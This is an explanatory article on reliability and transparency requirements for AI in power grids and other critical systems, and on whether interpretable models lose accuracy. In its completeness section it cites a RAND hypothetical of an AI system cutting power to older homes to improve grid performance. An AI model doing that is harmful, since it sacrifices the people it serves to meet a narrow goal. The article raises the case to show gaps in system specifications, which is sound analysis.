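# Transparency and the other reliability requirements for AI in critical systems

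## What do transparency, accuracy, completeness, error-checking and stability mean for AI in critical systems?

A critical system is one whose failure can cause death, serious injury or the loss of an essential service. Common examples are power grids, water works, railways and air traffic control. Operators have long run these systems with conventional software, in which programmers write out the rules step by step. With most current artificial intelligence (AI), engineers instead collect examples, and a training procedure adjusts the internal numbers of a model until its outputs fit those examples. The resulting rules exist only as numbers, millions of them in a large neural network, and a person cannot follow them.

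People who approve a critical system for use ask for more than a good average score. In an early statement of their demands, *AI and Critical Systems* (2020), Laplante, Milojicic and colleagues argued that because a failure can range from a minor anomaly to large-scale loss of life, the software has to give explainable results, and its recommendations have to be predictable and repeatable across a wide variety of inputs. Engineers now break such demands into properties that they can define and measure separately. The most common are accuracy, completeness, error-checking, stability and transparency.

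### Forecasting, advising and controlling

How much each property matters depends on what happens to the AI's output.

A forecasting model estimates a future quantity that people or other software use for planning. Grid operators forecast demand because generation has to match consumption at every moment. A typical model is trained on past demand, weather and calendar data. It uses tomorrow's weather forecast to predict demand for each hour, and the operator schedules power plants and reserves based on those predictions. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) lists demand forecasting among utilities' current uses of AI. Santee Cooper, a South Carolina utility, has partnered with Google on AI-driven forecasting, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

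An advisory system gives an operator a summary or a recommendation, and the operator decides what to do. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), a review from Idaho National Laboratory, describes a pilot at the California Independent System Operator, which oversees most of that state's grid. Staff had to sift through outage records and free-text reports by hand, often under time pressure. The pilot software extracts keywords from the reports, matches each outage with sensor, map and weather data, and presents the result in plain language, but it doesn't change anything on the grid by itself.

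In a closed loop, the system's output acts on the process without a person approving it. Voltage control is the standard research case. In 2020, Duan, Shi and colleagues presented a closed-loop controller called Grid Mind in *Deep-Reinforcement-Learning-Based Autonomous Voltage Control for Power Grid Operations*. They trained it by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, mostly in a simulator, and a numerical reward strengthens the ones that work. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* describes a prototype in the control centre of a Chinese utility, Jiangsu Electric Power, that exchanged data with the centre's energy management system every five minutes and computed each action in under 20 milliseconds. Even when installed in a control room, the same software is an adviser if an operator has to approve each command.

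Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems*, called the real-world use of such controllers underexplored. In 2025, Stewart and colleagues found utilities still cautious about full autonomy, but cited Entergy Louisiana's system as a success. It reads smart-meter data and has reportedly prevented 536 outages by automatically rerouting power and isolating problems. It also flags transformers for crews to replace, so it is hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from automatic control.

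Language models have started to blur these roles. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) describes a shift from separate models for forecasting, optimisation and control toward agents, which are language models connected to other software. These agents take a request in ordinary words, call outside solvers and coordinate a multi-step workflow. One request may involve a forecast, a recommendation and a command.

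### Accuracy

Accuracy is how often or how closely a system's outputs match the truth on a stated set of data. The choice of data matters as much as the score. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a voluntary framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends test sets that represent the expected conditions of use.

A common measure of accuracy for a numerical forecast is the mean absolute error, which is the average gap between forecast and outcome across all intervals, regardless of whether each forecast was too high or too low. An error that is small as a percentage can still be too large in practice. Frequency on a North American grid normally stays within a narrow band around 60 hertz, and Stewart and colleagues point out that a drop of 0.2 hertz is a major event. A frequency predictor with an average error of 0.2 hertz would therefore be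 useless, even though that error is only a third of one percent of 60 hertz.

Many grid tasks instead need a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a line has a fault. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Explicability and transparency of AI processing* (2025), a specification from the European telecommunications standards body, gives two measures for such tasks.

Precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

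Recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

An operator can use precision to judge how far to trust an alarm, and recall to judge how many real cases raise one. In ETSI's example, a program labels eight animals as dogs in a picture of twelve dogs and ten cats, and five of those eight are dogs. Its precision is 5/8, or 62.5%, and its recall is 5/12, or about 42%.

Both figures can differ greatly from the headline score when the event is rare, as faults are. If a fault occurs in 1 of every 10,000 monitoring intervals, a million intervals include 100 with faults and 999,900 healthy ones. A detector with 99% sensitivity (another word for recall) flags 99 of the faults. If it also has 99% specificity, which means that it raises no alarm in 99% of healthy intervals, it raises a false alarm in the other 1%, or 9,999 intervals. Only 99 of its 10,098 alarms are real, so its precision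 is about 1%.

With five-minute intervals, that means one fault roughly every five weeks and about three false alarms a day. An operator who ignored every alarm would be right 99 times in 100. The overall score hides all of this, since the detector classifies 99% of intervals correctly, and a box that never raised an alarm would score 99.99%. Better sensitivity barely helps: even at 100%, precision stays near 1%. The gain has to come from specificity, and at 99.99% about half of the alarms would be real. In general, with p for the fault rate, s for sensitivity and c for specificity,

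precision = s·p / (s·p + (1 − c)·(1 − p))

so the same detector has a different precision on every network whose fault rate differs. A vendor's precision figure from one utility tells another utility little until both know p.

### Completeness

Completeness means that the data, the specification and the tests cover all the conditions the system will meet. Gaps in each need a different fix, so it is useful to distinguish them.

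Missing data is the most familiar gap. Engineers measure it by the share of expected readings that arrive valid and on time, and by the number of examples of each event that the system must recognise. A file that looks complete can fall short on either measure. In their review, Stewart and colleagues warn that a zero in a sensor field may mean that the sensor is offline. A utility with ten years of complete records may still have data on only a dozen transformer failures, too few to train a purely data-driven model. Simulated faults can supply more examples, but simulators leave out edge cases that the modeller never thought of, and Stewart and colleagues estimate that simulator inaccuracies can add up to margins of around 10%.

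A missing requirement is a condition that nobody wrote down. If engineers train a controller to minimise energy losses but leave out the rule that voltage must stay within 5% of its nominal value, the controller may break that rule and still meet its stated goal perfectly. *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid*, from the US research organisation RAND, gives an ethical example in which an AI system might well cut power to older, less efficient homes if doing so improved grid performance. More data would not help, because the fault lies in the goal. The usual measure is traceability, the share of known hazards that lead to a written requirement and the share of requirements that lead to a test. This measure leaves out any hazard that nobody identified.

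A system's operating domain is the stated range of conditions in which it is meant to work, and its untested conditions are those within that range that no test has covered. There are too many conditions to test them all. A grid with 1,000 lines has 1,000 possible single-line outages, 499,500 possible pairs and more than 166 million triples, even if weather and demand stay fixed. POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* reports that Hendrik Hamann, an AI scientist at Brookhaven National Laboratory, said in a July 2026 talk that there are billions of plausible grid scenarios and that operators analyse only a few. Engineers can divide the operating domain into regions and report the share with at least one test, but that share depends on how coarsely they draw the regions.

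An ice storm can be missing from an AI system's training records, its rules for what to do and its tests all at once. RAND raises this concern about emergencies in general, in which an AI system might act erratically because its training data represent them poorly. A test would reveal the problem, but fixing it would require new data, a new rule or a narrower operating domain.

### Error-checking

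Error-checking means detecting faulty inputs, computations or outputs and handling them before they cause harm. Engineers can measure it by fault injection, in which they plant known errors and record what share the checks catch and how quickly. They also record how many good values the checks reject by mistake.

Input checks examine data before the model uses them. The simplest checks reject readings that are outside a physical range or have a stale timestamp. Better ones compare sensors. Stewart and colleagues note that a dip in voltage and frequency across the whole system is probably a real disturbance, while a dip at one sensor might be a bad measurement. Cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from the data, can show whether anyone altered a reading in transit, but not whether the sensor was wrong to begin with.

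Checks on the computation catch failures that occur between a good input and the output, such as a memory error, a solver that stops before it reaches an answer, or a result that arrives too late. Some utilities run a watchdog, a program that tracks processing time and the state of the input data and raises an alert when something looks abnormal. Another method is to run the computation twice on separate hardware and compare the results, which catches random hardware faults but not design errors, since both copies share them.

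Output checks compare a result with the limits it must respect. A runtime monitor does this during operation and can block an output or switch to a fallback controller. For language models, *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) proposes that the model interpret the request and plan the task, trusted engineering tools produce the numbers, and a verification gate test the result against physical and operational constraints before any value reaches the operator. The design is meant to keep a misreported voltage limit from spreading into a dispatch decision, which determines which power plants run and how much they generate. The gate stops that error only if it has the correct limit from an independent source, because it will pass the error on if it reads the limit from the same faulty record.

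As a further check, Laplante and colleagues wanted the model itself to identify situations in which it is not confident and alert human operators to take control. This helps only with errors that come with low confidence, because a model that is confidently wrong does not alert the operators.

Rare events also make it hard to know when checks can be relaxed. Stewart and colleagues advise utilities to test AI recommendations against simple rules, and say they can relax these checks as trust grows. The fault rate from the accuracy example is a reason to do this slowly. At 1 fault in 10,000 five-minute intervals, a year contains about ten faults. A detector that misses a quarter of all faults would still have a 6% chance of catching all ten, so a year without a miss is weaker evidence of reliability than it may seem.

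### Stability

Stability means bounded behaviour, but people use the word for at least three different things. A control engineer calls a process stable if it settles after a disturbance. In the simplest mathematical model, one quantity x, such as the deviation of a voltage from its target, is multiplied by a fixed factor a at every time step.

x(t+1) = a·x(t)

After t steps, the deviation is its starting value multiplied by a to the power t. A disturbance of 1 shrinks to 0.35 after ten steps if a = 0.9, but grows to 2.59 if a = 1.1 and keeps growing until something breaks or a protective device trips. The deviation shrinks only if the absolute value of a is below 1. If a is negative, the deviation alternates between too high and too low at each step.

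A controller works by changing a, the factor that multiplies a deviation at each step. If the process alone has a = 1.1 and a device subtracts 0.2 times the current deviation at each step, a falls to 0.9 and disturbances die out. Ten identical devices responding to the same reading subtract 2.0 times the deviation, which gives a = −0.9, an oscillation that still fades. An eleventh lowers a to −1.1 and the oscillation grows, even though every device pushes in the right direction and would pass a test on its own. Stewart and colleagues list synchronised responses that destabilise frequency or voltage among the operating risks of AI.

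Delay can also make a system unstable. A controller that subtracts 1.1 times the deviation cancels a disturbance in a single step, but if its reading is one step old, it produces an oscillation that grows by about 5% per step. Any discussion of stability should therefore include the time from sensor to command. In an example from the Idaho review, a battery has to respond within one second, but its data path takes five seconds.

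People can also be part of the loop. In a working paper, researchers at RAND ran thousands of simulations of a power grid and found that performance began to slip as more operators had AI. Operators with AI chose from a much wider range of actions, and those without it struggled to interpret and respond to them. This result comes from a simulation and may not carry over to a real control room, but it is consistent with the arithmetic above. Stability is a property of the whole process, so it can't be established by testing one model alone.

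Machine-learning researchers more often use "stability" to mean that a small change in the input should cause only a small change in the output. They measure it by the largest ratio of output change to input change over the inputs of interest. Laplante and colleagues describe the standard failure, an adversarial attack, in which someone alters an image of a road sign so slightly that it still looks real, yet the model's decision changes dramatically. Some functions cannot be perfectly smooth. A fault detector has to switch its alarm on at some threshold, and a tiny change near that threshold will flip its output. Engineers can choose the threshold and how much noise the detector should tolerate around it.

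The third meaning concerns the model over time. Conditions can change while the model stays the same, which engineers call drift. For example, when a new solar farm connects or households buy electric cars, last year's demand model starts to predict consistently too high or too low. Engineers watch for drift by tracking the error on recent data each month. An update can also change the model's outputs when conditions have not changed, so engineers run the old and new versions on a fixed set of cases and count how often the outputs differ. Most language models choose each word partly at random, so they can answer the same request differently twice. Even if both answers are acceptable, they fail to meet the repeatability requirement set by Laplante and colleagues.

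A system can have one kind of stability and lack another. For example, the voltage swings out of bounds even though the eleven devices' outputs change smoothly with their inputs and nobody has updated their software.

### Four things called transparency

Transparency means that a system is open to inspection, so people can examine its data, workings, limits and actions. In computer science, "transparent" often means nearly the opposite, describing a process that runs without the user noticing it, and ETSI sets that sense aside before giving its own definition. ETSI also distinguishes transparency from explicability, which means that people can account for or understand an action. Many authors call this explainability.

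Even when people agree on a definition of transparency, a request to make a system transparent can mean four different things. For example, suppose a controller lowers the tap on a voltage regulator, a device that adjusts voltage in small steps.

Documentation describes the controller before it acts, including its purpose, its training data and their sources, its operating domain, and who is liable if something goes wrong. It applies to every action but does not explain any particular one.

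An event log records what the system did. According to ETSI, a useful record identifies the time, the software versions, the hardware and the data involved. For example, an investigator could use it to establish that version 3.2 read a certain voltage at 14:05 and sent a command to lower the tap. Logging everything may be impractical because an AI system can make decisions so quickly that recording each one in detail overloads it. The specification therefore lets designers choose which events to log, provided they document the choice.

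An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow from input to output. Here the controller might be a short list of rules, such as lowering the tap when the voltage at a certain point exceeds its limit. Anyone who reads the list can work out why the controller acted and how it will respond to a given voltage.

A post-hoc explanation is an account of an opaque model's output that a separate method generates afterward. For example, the operator might read that high voltage at that same point weighed most in the decision. This may read exactly like the rule in the interpretable model, but unlike that rule, which is the controller itself, the explanation is a claim about the controller and can be false.

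The kind of explanation people need from an AI system depends on their role. Ward's *Interpretability requirements*, guidance from the University of York's programme on the safety of autonomous systems, distinguishes global explanations, which cover the logic of a whole model, from local ones, which cover a single decision. Developers mostly need global explanations, to predict where a model will misbehave and correct it. End users and accident investigators need local ones. Regulators need more than one kind because they have to judge a system before it runs and again after it fails.

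| Product | Main users | A measure | A typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Regulator, designer | Share of required items present and up to date | Engineers update the model and leave the document alone |
| Event log | Investigator, regulator | Share of sampled actions that an outsider can reconstruct | The log omits the input data or the software version |
| Interpretable model | Designer, regulator | Share of outputs that a person predicts correctly from the model | The model grows until nobody can follow it |
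| Post-hoc explanation | Operator, investigator | Fidelity: how closely the explanation matches what the model does | The account sounds plausible and is wrong |

An expert told Wilden in October 2026 that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. A proper event log would record what the system read and did, and building one is ordinary engineering. Explaining why is harder, and no amount of logging will do it for an opaque model. Transmission operators seem to be aware of the log problem, at least on paper. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) lists traceability and human oversight among the industrial requirements for agents that run grid studies.

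NIST's framework defines these terms differently. Transparency concerns "what happened", explainability concerns "how" the system reached a decision, and interpretability concerns "why", including what the decision means to the user. Interpretability in this sense is about the output's meaning, so readers comparing documents should check whether "interpretable" refers to a simple model or to a meaningful answer.

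### Why transparency is a different kind of requirement

A decision tree that fits on a page and a neural network with a million parameters could both control voltage and return the same command for every possible set of readings. They would be equally accurate, the grid would settle the same way after a disturbance, and an output check would block the same commands from each. They would differ only in how much a person could learn by inspecting them, which is a great deal for the tree and very little for the network.

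Accuracy, error-checking and stability describe how a system behaves. Completeness is a partial exception because it also covers the specification and the tests, but it still concerns the conditions the system will meet. Whether the tests included an ice storm, for example, does not depend on who is asking. Transparency describes what people can learn about all of this, so it depends on who they are. A page of equations is transparent to a control engineer but to almost no one else. Ward similarly notes that models that serve as their own explanation do not suit a non-technical audience.

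Transparency therefore cannot replace the other properties, since a rule that fits on a single page can still be wrong. NIST notes that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate or secure, but that it is difficult to determine whether an opaque system has those qualities, and to keep determining it as the system changes. So transparency makes the grid safer only if someone examines the system, notices the fault and has the authority to correct it.

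The 2020 statement by Laplante and colleagues mixes both kinds of requirement. Anyone can test repeatability from outside by giving a system the same input twice, while explainability depends on people. "Predictable" could be either, since it may mean that the outputs vary little or that a person can foresee them. Laplante and colleagues argue that models must be explainable because a model should detect when its confidence is low and call for a human operator, but a confidence score alone can trigger that handover. The better reason for an explanation is that the operator then has to take over a process in an unfamiliar state and would like to know what the system was responding to.

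Transparency can help an attacker copy a model, a threat ETSI covers in an annex, and it may expose trade secrets. The drawback engineers argue about most is a possible loss of performance. Documents and logs don't change the model, but requiring an interpretable one restricts which models engineers may use, and NIST warns that an organisation might then have to trade predictive accuracy for interpretability.

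## Do models that people can inspect make less accurate predictions?

Statisticians were already arguing in 2001 about the claim in NIST's warning. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, described two cultures in his field. Statisticians in the first, which he estimated at 98% of the field, assume a form for the process that produced the data, such as a linear equation, and estimate its parameters. Those in the second treat the process as unknown and look for any algorithm that predicts new cases well. Breiman favoured the second approach, but he thought the most accurate predictors were generally too complex for people to interpret, a problem he called the Occam dilemma.

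Breiman had measurements to support this. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that leads to a prediction, and he graded trees A+ for interpretability but B for prediction. A random forest combines the votes of perhaps a hundred trees, each built with some randomness. He gave forests an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability, because nobody can follow the combined vote. On ten datasets, he compared forests with single trees built by CART, an algorithm he and three colleagues had published in 1984.

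| Dataset | Single tree, error (%) | Random forest, error (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 5.9 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Ionosphere | 11.2 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| Diabetes | 25.3 | 24.2 | 1.1 |
| Glass | 30.4 | 22.0 | 8.4 |
| Soybean | 8.6 | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| Letters | 12.4 | 3.4 | 9.0 |
| Satellite | 14.8 | 8.6 | 6.2 |
| Shuttle | 0.062 | 0.007 | 0.055 |
| DNA | 6.2 | 3.9 | 2.3 |
| Handwritten digits | 17.1 | 6.2 | 10.9 |

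The forest made fewer errors on all ten datasets, and fewer than half as many on five of them. The gap in error rates was about one percentage point on the diabetes records, where both methods got roughly a quarter of cases wrong, and almost eleven points on handwritten digits. On the shuttle data both methods were nearly perfect. In 14,500 test cases, the forest made about one mistake and the other method about nine.

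In 2016 the US defence research agency, DARPA, illustrated the claim with a chart of prediction accuracy against explainability. The chart appeared in a call for research proposals under the agency's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* programme. Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, was at the accurate end and decision trees were at the explainable end. These positions were not based on data, and DARPA's slides for prospective bidders labelled the explainability axis "notional". DARPA used the chart to motivate research into methods that would be both accurate and explainable, so the chart is poor evidence that the two conflict.

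In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, called it a myth that models people can inspect must be less accurate. She objected that a chart showing this trade-off had no units, and that it would be unfair to compare a 1984 tree algorithm with a 2018 neural network. Her claim was narrower than "myth" suggests. She argued that simple models often perform about as well as complex ones on structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with columns for a cable's age and load, but she accepted that deep learning had brought major gains on images.

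Rudin's main evidence from infrastructure was a project to predict electrical failures across New York City. The messy records combined free-text trouble tickets, new inspection reports and accounting data on cables going back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), she added that for manhole fires and explosions, complex methods such as boosting, which adds up many small trees that each correct the earlier ones, did no better than logistic regression. Logistic regression converts a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability, and power engineers could read the weights. Their comments helped her team correct the data and refine the problem, which improved accuracy more than any change of algorithm had.

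This is real evidence, but it comes from one project and was reported by someone who took part in it. It also doesn't show that a team should install the simple model. A team could use logistic regression to find the errors in its data, then train an opaque model on the corrected data. Rudin answers that in New York the most accurate models at the end of this process were still sparse, meaning they used only a few inputs.

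She also cited COMPAS, a proprietary system that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 inputs, yet a three-rule model that uses only age and the number of past crimes predicts just as accurately. Longer forms are also more likely to contain mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

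### What the gap measures

Breiman and Rudin both had data and reached opposite conclusions, partly because they were measuring different things. Let L(f) be the error of a model f on new cases. The cost of interpretability is then

gap = lowest L(f) among interpretable models − lowest L(f) among all models

This gap can't be negative, because the models in the second term include the interpretable ones. It can be zero even when the process that generates the data is complicated.

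For example, suppose a utility wants to predict which transformers will fail within a year. Old, overloaded transformers have failure probabilities between 60% and 90%, depending on a complex mix of other factors, and all the rest have probabilities between 5% and 30%. A model with the exact probability for every transformer would predict that the first group will fail and the second will survive. It would still be wrong whenever a transformer in the first group survived or one in the second failed. A decision tree with one question, "Is it old and overloaded?", makes the same predictions, so it is equally accurate. If the utility could replace only the ten riskiest transformers, the tree would do worse than the exact probabilities because it doesn't rank transformers within a group.

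Nobody observes this gap directly, because an experiment compares two particular models, and each usually has a higher error than the best model in its class.

measured gap = true gap + excess of the interpretable model − excess of the opaque model

When data are scarce, an opaque model often falls further short of the best accuracy its type can reach than an interpretable model does, because a flexible model fits chance patterns in the training sample. A simple model can therefore be more accurate in a test, even though the best possible simple model is never more accurate than the best possible opaque one. If the interpretable model is badly fitted, the measured gap in accuracy is larger than the gap between the best possible models.

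Rudin argues that the second problem affected Breiman's comparison. CART chooses one question at a time and does not search for the best overall tree. According to Rudin's 2025 paper, researchers can now find accurate, sparse trees within seconds or minutes, even for large datasets. Breiman measured the trees that CART found but drew a conclusion about trees in general. This objection weakens his conclusion but does not prove the opposite, because a better algorithm might close only part of a nine-point gap on letter recognition.

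The size of the gap also depends on which models count as interpretable. Linear models are too restrictive for many problems. Electricity demand, for instance, rises in both cold and hot weather, which no straight line can represent. A generalised additive model replaces each straight line with a curve and adds the curves up, so a person can still inspect the effect of temperature on its own. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey that Rudin co-wrote, found no evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but said there is almost always one between accuracy and sparsity, particularly for extremely small models. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how large a model can get before people can no longer follow it.

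### Why there may be a simple model among the good ones

Rudin's argument against Breiman relies on what Breiman named the Rashomon effect, in which many different models fit the same data about equally well. The name comes from a Japanese film in which four people give very different accounts of the same incident. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five of 30 variables for a regression, and Breiman found that many of the resulting equations usually come within 1% of the lowest error. He also trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting points and got 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error.

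The Rashomon set collects these models:

{f : L(f) ≤ L(best) + ε}

If the best model has an error of 8% and the allowed margin, ε, is one percentage point, the Rashomon set contains every available model with an error of 9% or less. In *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) measure this error on the training data. They measure the size of the set by the Rashomon ratio, which is the fraction of all the models under consideration that belong to the set.

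Rudin argues that a large set of models that perform about equally well probably contains a simple one. The argument starts with noise, which here means that the same inputs can lead to different outcomes. Noise makes a model's measured error vary more from sample to sample, so complex models do worse on new data. The analyst responds by choosing from a simpler class of models, and a larger fraction of that class performs about equally well.

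Each model can be treated as a point in a space where nearby points make similar predictions. If the Rashomon set is large, it may contain a whole ball of radius δ around some complex model. If the simple class has a member within δ of every complex model, at least one simple model must lie inside that ball. That simple model is then in the Rashomon set, so its error is within ε of the best. If the set contains several separate balls of this size, it contains several simple models.

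A rough calculation shows why size matters. Suppose that only one model in 10,000 is in the Rashomon set, but that there are 100,000 simple models, spread through the space as if at random. About ten of them should then be in the set, and the chance that none is would be

(1 − 0.0001)^100,000 ≈ 0.00005

Simple models are not a random sample, so all of them may fall outside the set of accurate models. The most important assumption is therefore that simple models can approximate complex ones. A small tree can approximate a smooth effect of three columns in a table, but not a good digit recogniser if each of its splits tests a single pixel. The set of accurate models also has to contain a ball, which a set of the same size made up of thin, scattered pieces might not. Low error on the training data also has to carry over to new cases. A model that is simple in the mathematical sense belongs to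 a smaller class of functions, but it may still be hard for a person to read.

Even when a simple model exists, finding it can be computationally very hard. Semenova and colleagues therefore suggest first running several standard algorithms on the data, which takes little computation. If they all perform similarly without overfitting, the Rashomon set may be large, and the search for an interpretable model is more likely to succeed.

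They also measured training error on 52 public datasets as models became more complex. In every case, the error fell at first, then levelled off while the share of good models shrank. The point where it levels off indicates how much complexity the data can support. On some datasets, a model that complex may already be too hard for a person to follow.

Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, had described a similar result in a published comment on Breiman's paper. His models with 27 to 36 inputs all performed the same on the test sample, and his scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman replied that this was an exception, but Rudin considers it the norm for noisy data.

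### Recent comparisons on tables

A benchmark gap may be nothing more than chance. Suppose an opaque model is 91.0% accurate on 2,000 test cases and an interpretable one is 90.2% accurate on a separate 2,000. The standard error of the difference, which is its typical variation from one pair of samples to another, is

√(0.910 × 0.090 / 2,000 + 0.902 × 0.098 / 2,000) ≈ 0.009

or about 0.9 points. That is larger than the gap of 0.8 points. A 95% interval for the true difference runs from about 1.0 point in favour of the interpretable model to 2.6 points in favour of the opaque one. The tester would need roughly 10,600 cases for each model before a gap of this size reached two standard errors.

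Testing both models on the same cases is more efficient, because only the cases where exactly one of them is right affect the difference. If the opaque model alone is right on 40 of 2,000 shared cases and the interpretable model alone is right on 24, the gap is still 0.8 points, but its standard error falls to about 0.4 points.

Older comparisons gave mixed results. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025), a review, describes work by Johansson and colleagues on 16 classification tasks in biology and drug research. Opaque ensembles were more accurate than decision trees and decision lists, but by a limited margin. Another study in the review examined real policy problems and found no direct trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Explanations*, still describe the question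 as contentious and note that interpretability has no objective measure.

The most accurate opaque models for tabular data now include tabular foundation models. These are large neural networks that developers train in advance, often on millions of synthetic tables. A user gives the model the labelled rows of a new table and the rows to predict, and it returns predictions without further training.

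Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, modified one such model, TabICL. The original converts each row into a list of numbers and passes it to a final neural network, which makes the prediction. They replaced that network with a weighted average of the known outcomes y in the training rows:

prediction = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ

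The weights sum to 1 and are larger for more similar rows, so a user can see which past cases a prediction came from. On 55 datasets of 645 to 109,099 rows, three versions of this method averaged 82.79% to 82.88% accuracy. TabICL averaged 83.05% as a single model and 83.33% as an ensemble. None of these differences was statistically significant.

This result does not rule out a loss of accuracy. The significance test compared the average ranks of 14 methods and required a difference of 2.68 places, so it could miss a small loss. An average can also hide a large loss on one dataset. The best of the three versions was about 0.17 points behind the single TabICL model on average, and a loss of 9 points on one dataset with none on the other 54 would give about the same average.

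A bigger problem is that most of the model is still opaque. A neural network determines which rows count as similar, so a user can see which past case had the largest weight but not why. There are also too many cases to read, because the weights were spread over the equivalent of 12% to 29% of the training rows, which would be at least 1,200 rows in a table of 10,000. When Miftachov and colleagues limited each prediction to five past cases, accuracy fell to 81.28%, nearly 1.8 points below the single TabICL model. None of the 14 methods was a sparse tree or an additive model, so the study doesn't test Rudin's claim about models that people can follow from input to output.

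### Readable rules for donor kidneys

Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate*, test this more directly, using a decision that can lead to deaths. In the United States, organ procurement organisations offer a donor kidney to patients in order of priority. A kidney that many patients decline may deteriorate before anyone accepts it. Pollack and colleagues predicted whether a patient would accept a kidney within the first 100 offers, so that staff could consider placing hard-to-place kidneys outside the usual order.

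They counted the loss from keeping a hard-to-place kidney in the queue as 1, and the loss from needlessly bypassing the queue as 0.5. If p is the probability of acceptance within 100 offers, keeping the kidney in the queue has an expected loss of 1 − p, and moving it out has an expected loss of 0.5p. The two are equal at p = 2/3, so the kidney should stay in the queue when p is higher.

Two readable models estimated p. One was a CART tree, and the other was a set of 80 rules extracted from a random forest, much as engineers distil a complex grid controller into a tree. Each model made a recommendation only if its entire 99% confidence interval for p was on one side of 2/3. If neither made a recommendation, or if the two disagreed, XGBoost, an opaque model built by boosting, was used instead. The rules decided 93.5% of the 21,574 test kidneys.

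The combined system was 80.2% accurate, against 81.5% for XGBoost alone. That gap is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The combined system's average decision cost was also 9.1% higher. XGBoost made the last 6.5% of decisions in both cases, and the published figures imply an increase of about 10% on the kidneys that the rules decided.

About two-thirds of the extra cost came from the 14.2% of kidneys for which only one of the two readable models made a recommendation. The cost was 28.0% higher than XGBoost's where only the tree made one and 20.0% higher where only the rule set did. Where both made the same recommendation, it was only 4.8% higher. The test data also included 2,738 discarded kidneys with reasonably good quality scores. XGBoost flagged 2,079 of them for faster placement and the rule-based system flagged 1,920, a difference of 159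 kidneys that patients might have received.

These figures may overstate the gap, because CART does not find the best possible tree. They also measure agreement with past decisions, some of which doctors may now regard as mistakes. Pollack and colleagues had an AI agent compare 113 of the rules with medical literature, and it proposed reversing eight of them. Six of the eight concerned donors with acute kidney injury, whose kidneys may do better than doctors used to assume. Clinicians still need to check those proposals. A model that reproduced an outdated practice would score well on this measure of accuracy, but someone reading its rules might notice the problem.

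### Images and waveforms

The case for simple models is weaker for raw sensor data. Unlike a column for transformer age, a single pixel means nothing by itself, and moving the camera slightly changes which pixel shows the crack in an insulator. Rudin adds that these problems have little noise in her sense. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so an opaque model can get close to zero error and the Rashomon effect may be much weaker. Breiman's results fit this explanation only roughly. The gaps were large for letters and digits and small for diabetes, but the gap was also more than eight points for the noisy glass data, which had only 214 samples.

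An image model is easier to inspect if it bases its decision on concepts that people recognise. In a concept bottleneck model, a neural network first estimates whether the image contains features such as whiskers and a tail, and a simpler final step uses only those estimates to predict "cat". Debot and Marra (2025) explain in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* that early versions lost significant accuracy because the chosen concepts rarely capture everything that matters. For example, a model that inspects insulators using only the concepts "crack" and "burn mark" would miss a fault that shows only as faint discolouration.

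Designers can recover the accuracy by adding a side channel, which carries extra information from the image to the final step without going through the concepts. But the side channel may carry the answer, in which case the final step would look simple without showing how the model reached its prediction. Debot and Marra measure how much a model relies on the side channel by switching it off and counting how often the prediction stays the same.

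Even a complete list of concepts isn't always enough for accurate predictions. Suppose an alarm should sound when exactly one of two breakers is open. The two breaker positions contain all the necessary information, but no weighted sum of them with a single threshold gives the right answer in all four cases.

With waveforms, engineers can often calculate meaningful features first, such as the peak current or the energy at each frequency, and give those to a simple model. Breiman used this approach in the 1970s to detect chlorine in chemical compounds from their mass spectra, which are measurements of the fragments that a compound breaks into. His team studied the known signs of chlorine and wrote 1,500 yes-or-no questions about a spectrum. The resulting decision tree was 95% accurate both for compounds with chlorine and for those without it. The people who designed the questions did much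 of the work that the model would otherwise have done, and a tree of this kind can't use any pattern that they leave out.

### Predictions in power systems

Power-system tasks differ in how much they resemble these cases. Predicting failures from maintenance records is a noisy problem in which the data columns have clear meanings, and the New York project found little or no difference in accuracy between models that people can inspect and models that they can't.

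Simple models are less suited to stability assessment, which predicts whether the grid will settle after a disturbance such as the loss of a line. Engineers often get the training labels from a simulator, which normally gives the same answer each time for the same grid state and disturbance, so the labels lack the kind of noise that Rudin's argument relies on. Whether a grid state is safe can also depend on combinations of loads. For example, two lines may each be able to carry a heavy load, but not both at once. A small decision tree can represent one such pair, but not the hundreds of thousands of pairs in a large grid.

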